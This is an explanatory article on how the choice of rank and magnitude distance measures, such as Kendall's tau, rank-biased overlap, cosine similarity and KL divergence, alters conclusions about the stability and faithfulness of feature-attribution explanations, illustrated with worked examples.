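# How the choice of distance measure shapes conclusions about explanation stability and faithfulness

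## What is measured when two explanations are compared

Explainable AI research develops methods for showing why a machine learning model produced a particular output. Many of these methods score how important each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) was to one prediction. The set of scores is called an attribution. Researchers evaluate attributions largely by comparing them before and after a small change to the input, between runs, or between rival methods. Every comparison needs a measure, which is a rule that turns two explanations into one number for how alike or how far apart they are. There are many measures, and the choice between them can decide the result.

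A short medical text illustrates this. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, took a patient's description of heartburn, choking and vomiting, which a language model had matched to a diagnosis. They changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", under the condition that the model's diagnosis stay the same. They then compared the explanations of the two predictions. These were the six most important words in each:

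| Rank | Original text | Importance | Changed text | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heartburn | 1.77 | heartburn | 2.16 |
| 2 | eat | 0.59 | choking | 0.35 |
| 3 | vomit | 0.35 | puked | 0.34 |
| 4 | choking | 0.26 | eat | 0.33 |
| 5 | feel | 0.17 | like | 0.11 |
| 6 | lot | 0.15 | pain | 0.09 |

The pair scores 0.90 out of 1 on a weighted version of the Jaccard index, which measures how many words the explanations share and gives important words more weight. It scores 0.10 on a measure that the paper labels Kendall's tau, and between 0.48 and 0.75 on seven other measures. Burger and colleagues count an attack on an explanation as successful once the explanation's similarity to the original drops below a threshold. At one of their thresholds, 50%, changing the two words counts as a successful attack under the measure labeled Kendall's tau but not under the weighted Jaccard index.

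Part of the gap between the two scores comes from how the lower one, Kendall's tau, was computed. Kendall's tau normally counts pairs of features whose order flips, but the paper's formula counts positions at which the two lists hold different words. Among the top six, only "heartburn" keeps its position. Weighted Jaccard is high largely because "heartburn" is in both lists and carries about five times the weight of "vomit".

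### How methods produce attributions

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) sorts the common explanation methods into gradient-based and perturbation-based ones. The simplest gradient method takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) presents integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real input, then multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from baseline to input. The resulting attributions add up to the model's output on the real input minus its output on the baseline.

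Perturbation methods need no access to the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which generates variants of the input, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients are the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory to define a feature's importance as its average contribution to the output over all combinations of the other features. With 20 features, there are 524,288 combinations for each feature, so practical versions of SHAP rely on sampling. They also need a replacement for each "absent" feature, which they usually draw from a background set of other cases.

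LIME and SHAP values do not share a unit. A LIME value is a regression coefficient, while a SHAP value is a contribution to the model's output. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 24 of whom considered values from different methods not directly comparable. A distance measure based on raw sizes is therefore easier to justify when both explanations come from the same method.

### Stability, manipulation and faithfulness

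Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or the method is run again. Researchers also call it robustness, sensitivity or continuity. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which rerunning the method changes the explanation. A credit model refuses a loan with high confidence. One SHAP run ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another run on the same model and applicant ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

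Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) make the standard case for stability in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, arguing that an explanation valid around a point should remain roughly constant near it. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) object that a model can reach the same label by different internal routes, and that an explanation *should* change where the model's behaviour changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola partly anticipate this objection. They write that someone debugging a model may want the explanation to include the model's erratic reliance on background noise, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon wants only what the model uses consistently. A poor stability score may thus reflect a faulty explanation method or an erratic model, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

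Manipulation is a deliberate change to an input or a model that alters the explanation while the prediction stays nearly the same. The heartburn text is an example. Burger and colleagues use the similarity measure both to score the outcome and to guide the search, picking the replacement word that lowers the similarity most at each step. A different measure can therefore lead to a different text.

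Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is whether the explanation makes sense to a person. An explanation can look odd because the explanation method failed or because the model relies on something odd. Stability does not guarantee faithfulness either, since a method that returned the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model. There is no standard test for these qualities, and the review sorted the metrics from 362 relevant publications into 41 groups.

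### Where distances enter

In a stability test, the tester alters an input slightly, checks that the model still makes the same prediction, and compares the two explanations. The first step requires a distance between inputs, such as the number of words replaced or the largest change to any pixel. The second requires a distance between model outputs. Many tests require only that the predicted label stay the same, but *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), a study of attack detection for internet-connected devices, also required that the model's confidence in an attack change by no more than 0.05. The third step requires a distance between explanations. In a typical faithfulness test, the tester removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the output moves, so the distance between outputs is itself the result.

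Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola combine two of these distances in the local Lipschitz ratio, named after a mathematical condition that limits how fast a function can change. For an input x with explanation e(x), it is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂, over all inputs x′ within a small distance ε of x.

The double bars with a subscript 2 stand for the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. A large ratio means that the explanation changes sharply somewhere close to x. In one example from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, an image classifier labels a photograph a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308 and gives an almost indistinguishable copy the same label with probability 0.7307, yet the two explanations differ markedly. No value of the ratio is ideal in itself, so they use it only to compare methods.

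That comparison depends on which norm is used in the numerator. For example, if each of a model's 100 features shifts by 0.01, the input moves a Euclidean distance of 0.1. In response, method A might change one attribution by 0.3, while method B might change sixteen attributions by 0.05 each.

| Norm for the explanations | Method A | Method B | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 | 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 | B |
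| Sum of absolute changes | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | A |
| Largest single change | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 | 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 | B |

The norm in the denominator, which measures the change in the input, can also affect the comparison. If both methods are tested on the same altered input, changing this norm multiplies both ratios by the same factor and preserves their order. But each method's ratio is taken at its worst case in the neighbourhood, and the two worst cases can occur at different inputs. Suppose A's explanation moves by 0.3 only when a single feature shifts by 0.1, and B's moves by 0.2 only when all 100 features shift by 0.01. Both shifts have Euclidean length 0.1, so the ratios are 3 and 2. If the distance between inputs is instead the largest change in any single feature, the shifts have lengths 0.1 and 0.01, and the order reverses, with ratios of 3 and 20.

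Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mix two input norms. They divide by the Euclidean distance, but to make computation easier, they search a box in which each feature may move by up to ε. For a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale image, a box with ε = 0.1 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 22.4.

Later work has changed other parts of the formula. *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness* (2024) points out that the ratio can approach infinity as x′ approaches x, even where the SHAP values hardly differ, and replaces the maximum with an average. Agarwal and colleagues offer three denominators: the change in the input, in the model's internal representation, or in its raw output scores. They leave the choice of norm open. Their numerator uses the *percentage* change in each attribution, so that methods with very different ranges become comparable.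 However, this can let the least important features dominate the score, because a change from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as 100%, while a change from 0.50 to 0.60 counts as only 20%.

### Head and tail

Most attributions have a few large values (the head) and many small ones (the tail). No natural boundary separates the two, so researchers usually set one by looking only at the top three, five or ten features.

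People who work with explanations mostly look at the top-ranked features. In interviews by Krishna and colleagues, 21 of 25 data scientists called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen also paid close attention to the order within that set. Lower-ranked features can matter too. Sixteen of the 25 checked the relative order of particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score, which need not be near the top. But the order of features with almost no importance may be little more than noise. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) warn in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* that when data has many unimportant features, this random ordering can lower every method's rank-based score.

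Three short lists make the issue concrete. Each gives the importance of seven features, A to G, and the values add up to 1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Head swap | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Tail reversal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The head swap and the tail reversal can't be ranked by size until someone chooses a measure. The head swap gives the prediction a new leading reason and leaves five features in place, while the tail reversal keeps both main reasons and reverses the order of the features below them. A loan applicant who wants to know the main ground for a refusal would notice only the head swap, whereas an analyst checking whether C matters more than G would notice only the tail reversal.

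### Reversals and changes of size

A reversal is a change of measure that turns a finding round, for example from "A is more stable than B" to "B is more stable than A". Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues report one. They explained simple models whose true feature contributions they could calculate exactly, and scored LIME, SHAP and a third method, local permutation importance, against the truth on 20 datasets. Permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other cases and averages the change in output. For logistic regression it beat LIME on Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the features, by 0.55 to 0.497. LIME beat permutation importance on both measures that use the sizes of the values, cosine similarity and Euclidean similarity, by 0.702 to 0.646 and by 0.397 to 0.394. (The paper's tables disagree about which pair of figures belongs to which measure,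 but LIME leads in both.)

The reversal is real but narrow, since one of LIME's leads is only 0.003 and SHAP came last on all three measures. These figures come from standardised data. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues instead rescaled the features by their minimum and maximum, SHAP came first for logistic regression on all three measures. Changing the data preparation therefore affected SHAP's rank more than changing the measure did.

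Switching measures often changes only the size of the difference between two explanations. The same paper compares two explanations with a true list of 0.32, 0.20, 0.42. The first, 0.21, 0.10, 0.32, has a Spearman correlation of 1 with the truth and a cosine similarity of 0.99. The second, 0.21, 0.30, 0.12, scores −1 and 0.81. The first explanation scores higher on both measures, but by a much larger margin on Spearman correlation.

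The worse explanation's scores also show why raw numbers from different measures cannot be compared directly. Its ranking is exactly backwards, so its Spearman correlation is −1, the lowest possible score, yet its cosine similarity of 0.81 looks like near-agreement. Cosine similarity cannot fall below 0 when all the values are positive, so the two scores are on different scales. The ordinary Jaccard index for the top five features has a third scale. If one of the five changes, the index drops from 1 to 0.67, with no possible score in between, because the two lists share four features out of six. The 50% threshold in the heartburn case has this problem because it assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same amount of change on nine different measures. Judging whether a score is high or low requires a reference level, the distance expected from chance or ordinary variation, which Hwang and colleagues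 calculate separately for each measure they use.

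## Measures that compare rankings

Rank measures keep the order of the features in an attribution and discard the sizes of the values, so they can be used to compare methods whose values have different units. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses rank correlations in its stability tests partly because rescaling an attribution does not change them. But rank measures differ in how much weight they give to a change at each position in the order. In the example lists, the original order is A B C D E F G, the head swap gives B A C D E F G, and the tail reversal gives A B G F E D C.

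### Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and the footrule

Kendall's tau compares features two at a time. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same feature ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With n features, C concordant pairs and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical lists and −1 for reversed lists. Seven features form 21 pairs. The head swap flips only the pair A and B, so tau is (20 − 1)/21 = 0.905. The tail reversal flips all ten pairs among C, D, E, F and G, so tau is (11 − 10)/21 = 0.048.

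Swapping two neighbours flips exactly one pair, which lowers tau by 4/(n(n − 1)) wherever the swap happens. John Kemeny deliberately built this property into the tau distance, which he derived from axioms in 1959. One axiom requires that when two rankings differ only within a segment, the position of that segment should not matter (Farnoud, 2013).

When a ranking has a long tail, Kendall's tau depends mostly on the order of the features in it, because most pairs lie there. If five of 50 features form the head, only 10 of the 1,225 pairs lie within the head, while 990 lie within the tail. Reversing the whole head leaves tau at 0.98, whereas randomly shuffling only the tail lowers it to 0.19 on average.

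Spearman's rho uses the number of places d that each feature moves:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

In the head swap, two features move one place each, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/336 = 0.964. In the tail reversal, C and G move four places, D and F move two, and E stays, so Σd² is 40 and rho is 0.286. Swapping two neighbours again has the same effect anywhere in the list, but squaring gives long moves more weight. One feature that moves four places adds 16 to the sum, while four features that move one place each add 4 in total. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore use tau for individual explanations, where single inversions matter, and rho for overall trends.

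Spearman's footrule, F = Σ|d|, adds up the moves without squaring them. It gives distances of 2 and 12, out of a possible 24 for seven features. The corresponding tau distances, K, which count discordant pairs, are 1 and 10. *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) builds on a theorem by Diaconis and Graham that K ≤ F ≤ 2K for any two orderings of the same items. Switching between tau and the footrule can therefore reverse the order of two comparisons only if their tau distances differ by less than a factor of two.

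### Overlap among the top features

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two lists have in common. A swap costs nothing unless it carries a feature across the cutoff, so the result depends on where the cutoff falls:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tail reversal | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1 |

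With k = 1, the head swap counts as a complete change and the tail reversal as no change. With k = 2, neither counts as a change. From k = 3 to k = 6, only the tail reversal does.

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. If two top-k lists share m features, the overlap is m/k and the Jaccard index is m/(2k − m). For a fixed k, both rise with m, so they always put two single comparisons in the same order, but they can order averages differently. Suppose method A keeps all of its top five features in one test and none in another, while method B keeps three in both. Mean overlap is higher for B (0.60 versus 0.50), but the mean Jaccard index is higher for A (0.50 versus 0.43).

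Neither measure detects a change of order within the top k. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, object that two top-ten lists in opposite orders would count as very close. They instead compare the lists at every depth up to k and combine the results. *Rank agreement* is stricter and counts only the top-k features that have the same rank in both lists. It is one of six measures that Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, adopt from Krishna and colleagues. At k = 2, rank agreement is 0 for the head swap and 1 for the tail reversal, but at k = 5 it is 0.6 for both.

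### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for comparing search results. It takes the overlap at every depth and gives deeper levels less weight:

RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × Σ A(d) pᵈ, over all depths d = 1, 2, 3, …

A(d) is the top-d overlap, as in the table above. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, is the probability that a reader goes on from each item to the next. Such a reader looks at 1/(1 − p) items on average, or two items at p = 0.5 and ten at p = 0.9.

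The head swap loses agreement only at depth 1, which has weight 1 − p, so its RBO is simply p. The tail reversal loses agreement at depths 3 to 6, and its RBO is

1 − (1 − p)(p²/3 + p³/2 + 2p⁴/5 + p⁵/6).

| p | Head swap | Tail reversal | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.912 | Head swap |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | Nearly tied |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.941 | Tail reversal |

The order reverses at about p = 0.901, so the parameter alone can decide which change is larger.

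Swapping the features in places i and i + 1 lowers RBO by (1 − p)pⁱ⁻¹/i. At p = 0.5, swapping the top two features lowers RBO about 190 times as much as swapping the sixth and seventh, but at p = 0.95 only about eight times as much. The reduction from swapping the top two also falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so a fixed threshold such as "similarity below 0.6" becomes much harder to reach as p rises.

One way to choose p is to decide how much of the score the top features should determine. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023), a study of attacks on LIME, put 90% of the weight on the top five features for film reviews, 95% on the top three for descriptions of symptoms, and 95% on the top two for a set of very short texts. A feature in place i counts towards the agreement at every depth from i onwards, and calculating the weights this way gives p values of about 0.76, 0.51 and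 0.35. With all three values, the head swap is the larger change.

Burger, Chen and Le preferred RBO because, in their assessment, it alone met four requirements: giving higher ranks more influence, accounting for feature weights, comparing lists that contain different features, and comparing lists of different lengths. RBO accounts for feature weights only in a limited sense, because its weights come from the ranks and its formula contains no attribution values. The top two features therefore count the same whether their values are 0.40 and 0.39 or 0.70 and 0.05.

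Changing p does not always change a finding. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares four methods that rank segments of a language model's context by their influence on the output. It measures how consistent each method's rankings are between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The comparison between methods stayed largely the same at p = 0.5 and p = 0.8. Both values put most of the weight on the top of the ranking, though. The top two places carry 89% of the weight at 0.5 and 60% at 0.8, but would carry only 27% at 0.95.

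### Weighted versions of tau and the footrule

Kumar and Vassilvitskii make tau and the footrule sensitive to position by setting a penalty δ for swapping each pair of neighbouring places. A feature that moves gets a weight w equal to the average penalty over the places it crosses, and a feature that stays put gets a weight of 1. The weighted tau distance is the sum of wᵢwⱼ over all discordant pairs. The weighted footrule multiplies each feature's weight by the change in the total weight at or above its place, then sums the results. Swapping two neighbours therefore gives a distance of δ² under tau and 2δ² under the footrule.

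The squaring matters when the penalties for swaps come from data. One of their schemes uses the rates at which Yahoo users clicked on search results, which were 48.8% for first place, 14.6% for second and 8.9% for third. The drop from first to second is six times the drop from second to third, so after squaring, the measure penalizes a swap between first and second place 36 times as heavily as one between second and third.

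Another way to weight tau is to give each discordant pair a weight based on its two ranks. Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, used a tau distance for feature rankings that cuts the lists after ten places and imposes a penalty of 1/k on any swap involving rank k. Since every swap involves two ranks, such a rule also needs a way to combine the two penalties, such as adding or multiplying them.

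Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, instead take the weights from the attributions. A feature's weight is the product of its values in the two lists. Their tau distance multiplies the weights of the two features in each discordant pair and sums these products. Their version of Spearman's rho sums each feature's squared rank difference times its weight. Both measures therefore combine rank and magnitude.

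The table shows the results of these approaches for the example lists. In the first two rows, a swap has a weight of 1 at the top, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The next two rows give each rank k a weight of 1/k and divide by the total weight of all pairs, so that identical lists score 1.

| Measure | Head swap | Tail reversal | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Vassilvitskii's tau (distance) | 1.00 | 1.25 | Tail reversal |
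| Kumar and Vassilvitskii's footrule (distance) | 2.00 | 1.35 | Head swap |
| Tau with rank weights added (similarity) | 0.807 | 0.438 | Tail reversal |
| Tau with rank weights multiplied (similarity) | 0.616 | 0.642 | Head swap |
| Ibrahim and colleagues' tau (distance) | 0.0144 | 0.0001 | Head swap |
| Ibrahim and colleagues' rho (distance) | 0.24 | 0.09 | Head swap |

The name "weighted tau" is therefore not enough to determine which change counts as larger. In the first row, the tail reversal counts as larger because of feature E, which gets a weight of 1 because it stays in the middle while the tail reverses around it. E's four pairs contribute 0.93 of the total of 1.25. If E had the same weight as its neighbours D and F, the total would be 0.53 and the head swap would be the larger change.

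Kumar and Vassilvitskii prove that their position-weighted tau and footrule distances, like the unweighted versions, stay within a factor of two of each other. In their comparison on about 80,000 search queries, adding position weights raised the correlation between tau and the footrule from 0.960 to 0.978. Two measures that agree closely across many cases can still give opposite results in a particular one, as the first two rows of the table show.

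### Ties and signs

Many explanations give several features the same value, usually zero. *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* (2023) reports that many features in its lists had zero importance and were therefore ordered randomly, and gives this as a reason for using RBO instead of tau.

Tie-breaking can change how similar two rankings appear. In the example lists, suppose two explanations agree on A and B and give the other five features a value of zero. If the software lists tied features in column order, both rankings are identical and tau is 1. If it orders them at random, tau averages 0.52 and can fall to 0.048, the same score as when the tail is fully reversed. With random ordering, RBO at p = 0.9 averages 0.93 and cannot fall below 0.90. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) calls arbitrary tie-breaking unacceptable where large sets of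 elements have the same score.

Two standard versions of tau treat ties differently. Tau-a counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant but keeps it in the denominator, which gives 11/21 = 0.52 in this example. Tau-b reduces the denominator to account for ties and gives 1. Mikriukov and colleagues print a formula that divides by all pairs, but they compute tau with the Python library SciPy, whose default is tau-b. They keep only LIME's ten largest attributions, and one of their datasets has 16 features. If the other six count as zeros, two identical explanations score 0.875 with the printed formula and 1 with SciPy's default.

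Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define three versions of RBO. One treats tied items as sharing a rank, one averages over all possible orders of the tied items, and one corrects for the information that ties remove. In the example with five zeros, averaging gives 0.93 at p = 0.9 and the other two versions give 1. Corsi and Urbano found that the treatment of ties changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons between search rankings with ties, and in about 70% of comparisons between simulated rankings. They advise against breaking ties by a fixed rule such as document ID, because this puts tied items in the same order in both lists and inflates similarity. Breaking ties between features by column order has the same effect.

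The ranking of features also depends on whether it uses signed or absolute values. An attribution can be negative when a feature counts against the prediction, and researchers usually rank features by absolute value. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of four features with attributions of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The second feature ranks first by absolute value but last by signed value, and tau between these two rankings of the same explanation is −0.33. Ranking by absolute value also hides changes of sign. If −0.9 became 0.9, the ranking would stay the same, although the feature would now support the prediction. *Signed rank agreement*, another of the six measures that Schwarzschild and colleagues use, detects this change because it requires both the rank and the sign to match.

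### Lists that contain different features

Tau, rho and the footrule assume that both lists contain the same features. Explanations of text often break this assumption, because replacing a word removes one feature and adds another. Cutting both lists after the top few features has the same effect.

Fagin and colleagues extend tau by inferring the order of a pair of features from each list where possible, even when a feature is missing. If one list contains both features and the other contains only one, the feature missing from the second list must rank below the one present. If each list contains a different one of the two, the pair counts as a disagreement. If one list contains both and the other contains neither, the second list gives no information about their order, and the penalty for the pair can be 0 (optimistic) or 1/2 (neutral).

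In the heartburn example, the two lists of six words share "heartburn", "eat" and "choking", which leaves nine different words and 36 pairs. Twelve pairs are discordant, and in another six, both words appear in one list and neither appears in the other. The distance is therefore 12 under the optimistic choice and 15 under the neutral one, or tau values of 0.33 and 0.17. For the footrule, Fagin and colleagues place every missing feature just below the end of the list, here in seventh place, which gives a distance of 18 out of a possible 42. All these scores treat "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated words, but synonym weighting would count them as similar.

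The extended tau also violates the triangle inequality, which people tend to expect a distance to satisfy. Fagin and colleagues compare three lists of two items each: (1, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 4). The first is at distance 1 from the second, and the second is at distance 2 from the third, but the first and third are at least 4 apart. An attack that replaces words one at a time can therefore move an explanation further overall than the sum of its steps. The footrule with a fixed place for missing features does not have this problem.

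RBO needs no special rule, because the overlap at each depth is defined for any two lists. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (2026) uses RBO for this reason to compare explanation methods for recommender systems. For the heartburn lists, RBO is 0.75 at p = 0.5 and 0.56 at p = 0.9.

### Short lists and the remainder of RBO

RBO is an infinite sum, but explanations are finite and often short. Stopping the sum at depth k leaves out a weight of pᵏ, so two identical lists score 1 − pᵏ instead of 1. With seven features, this score is 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.52 at p = 0.9 and 0.30 at p = 0.95. The usual solution is to assume that the agreement at the last depth continues forever, which adds A(k)pᵏ to the sum. All the RBO scores above include this term.

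The added term is exact when both lists contain all the features, because agreement at the last depth is then always 1, but it is a guess when the lists stop early. The original and the tail reversal become A B C and A B G when cut after three features. At p = 0.9, their RBO falls from 0.90 to 0.73, because the added term is now calculated as if a third of the features differed at every further depth. The head swap still scores 0.90, so cutting the lists makes the tail reversal the larger change, although the two scored almost the same on the full lists.

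Webber and colleagues also provide a lower and an upper bound, which assume the least and the most possible agreement among the unseen items. For the rankings A B C and A B G, the bounds are 0.41 and 0.97 at p = 0.9, and 0.89 and 0.96 at p = 0.5. When p is high and the lists are short, the score therefore depends mostly on the unseen items. Ties are another source of uncertainty, which Corsi and Urbano treat separately in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*

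List length affects published scores too. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) compares two explanation methods for tree-based models, SHAP's TreeExplainer and TreeInterpreter. The median RBO between their rankings was 0.77 on all features, 0.65 on the top five and 0.61 on the top three. The paper concludes that the methods differ significantly in their top features, and that in more than half of the cases they share only one of the top three. The scores alone do not establish these conclusions, because shortening the lists can lower RBO even when the top two features are identical, as in the tail reversal. At p = 0.61, two lists with the same three features score exactly 0.61 if they differ only in the order of the first two.

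## Measures that compare sizes and distributions

Magnitude measures use the sizes of the values as well as their order. Some work on any list of numbers. Others compare probability distributions, so they apply directly to a language model's next-word probabilities, but attributions must first be converted into distributions.

### L2, cosine and Pearson

In symbols, the Euclidean distance, or L2, between two lists p and q is

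L2 = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

In the example lists, the head swap moves A and B by 0.10 each, so the L2 distance is √0.02 = 0.141. The tail reversal moves C and G by 0.08 each and D and F by 0.04 each, so the distance is √0.016 = 0.126.

Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists feature by feature, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both lists:

cosine = Σpᵢqᵢ / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖).

Cosine similarity gives 0.963 for the head swap and 0.971 for the tail reversal. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's mean before doing the same calculation, gives 0.923 and 0.938.

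The head swap is the larger change on all three measures. The measures must rank the two changes the same way here because both altered lists contain the original's seven values in a different order. Their vector lengths and means therefore match the original's, so both similarities fall in proportion to the squared L2 distance.

The three measures can disagree when the attribution values change. If every attribution doubles, L2 is 0.52, more than three times its value for the head swap, while cosine and Pearson stay at 1. If every attribution rises by 0.1, Pearson again stays at 1, but cosine drops to 0.969, slightly below its score for the tail reversal. It can be wrong to ignore such changes. SHAP values, for example, add up to the model's output minus a baseline, so if they all double, the prediction is twice as far from the baseline.

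Pearson correlation also depends on features that neither explanation uses. Adding 93 features with a value of zero to both lists raises the head swap's Pearson correlation from 0.923 to 0.962 but leaves its cosine similarity at 0.963. A Pearson score for an image with thousands of blank pixels therefore can't be compared with one for a table with seven columns.

### Total variation distance and the divergences

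Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten ways to compare probability distributions and show that the choice can change both how fast a process appears to converge and how it does so. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of absolute differences:

TVD = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|.

The share of the total that has to move to turn one list into the other is 0.10 for the head swap and 0.12 for the tail reversal.

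Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two lists, using the first list as weights:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The KL divergence from the original list is 0.029 for the head swap and 0.156 for the tail reversal. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ, but they are equal here because each change swaps values between pairs of features.

If q is zero for a feature where p is not, KL(p‖q) is infinite. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each list with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

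JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

JSD is symmetric and reaches its maximum when the two lists share no features. That maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69), or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. JSD is 0.007 for the head swap and 0.036 for the tail reversal.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use JSD to find the sentences in a document on which a language model's answer depends. They remove one sentence at a time, calculate the JSD between the model's probabilities before and after the removal for each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, and add up the results. They prefer JSD to KL partly because swapping the two distributions in KL can reverse the ranking of sentences. The sum can exceed ln 2, the maximum for a single token, so long answers can score higher than short ones. Some of the printed scores must also be on another scale, because the answer "Amos and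 Wilfrid Ayre" scores 41.86, which would require at least 42 tokens even in bits, where the maximum per token is 1.

### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance (also called earth mover's distance) accounts for how similar two features are, unlike the measures so far. It is the least total work needed to turn one list into the other, where the work of moving weight is the amount moved times the distance between the features.

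*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) notes that Wasserstein distance equals TVD when all features are at distance 1 from each other. With other distances between features, the two measures can differ greatly. If A to G are pixels in a row, one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance is still 0.10 for the head swap, but it is 0.40 for the tail reversal because some of the weight moves four places. If A and B are unrelated words at distance 1, and C to G are near-synonyms at distance 0.1 from each other, the Wasserstein distance for the tail reversal is only 0.012.

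Gibbs and Su give an example in which a small share of the weight moves far. Moving 1% of the weight by 100 units gives a TVD of 0.01 but a Wasserstein distance of 1. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) describes the opposite case, in which an even distribution gains ripples. As the ripples narrow, the Wasserstein distance from the even distribution approaches zero, while the TVD stays the same. Similarly, shifting all the highlighted pixels in a heat map by one pixel gives a small Wasserstein distance but possibly a large TVD.

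The distance between two pixels can be measured from their positions, but there is no obvious distance between the columns of a table, such as income and age. Li and colleagues raise the same objection for language models, since there is no standard distance between the 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary of one of their models. A distance based on spelling, for example, would put "Paris" closer to "Party" than to "Lyon".

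The requirements of the seven measures are as follows:

| Measure | Input | Effect of zeros | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Any numbers in the same unit | None | 0 upwards |
| Cosine | Any numbers, not all zero | None | −1 to 1 |
| Pearson | Any numbers, not all equal | None | −1 to 1 |
| TVD | Non-negative, sum to 1 | None | 0 to 1 |
| KL | Non-negative, sum to 1 | Can be infinite | 0 upwards |
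| JSD | Non-negative, sum to 1 | None | 0 to 0.69 |
| Wasserstein | Non-negative, sum to 1, with distances between features | None | 0 to the largest distance |

### Where the weight falls

A short derivation shows how KL treats the head and the tail. Write the second list as q = p + d, where the shifts dᵢ add up to zero. Expanding the logarithm gives

KL(p‖q) = −Σ pᵢ ln(1 + dᵢ/pᵢ) = −Σ dᵢ + Σ dᵢ²/(2pᵢ) − Σ dᵢ³/(3pᵢ²) + …

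The first sum is zero, and for small shifts the cubic and later terms are negligible. This leaves

KL ≈ ½ Σ dᵢ²/pᵢ.

Oroguchi, Inoue and Sugiyama (2024) derive this expression in *Manifold-based transformation of probability distributions* and show that it holds for both directions of KL. The squared L2 distance is Σdᵢ², without the division by pᵢ. Under KL, a given shift therefore counts 20 times as much for a feature with a value of 0.02 as for one at 0.40.

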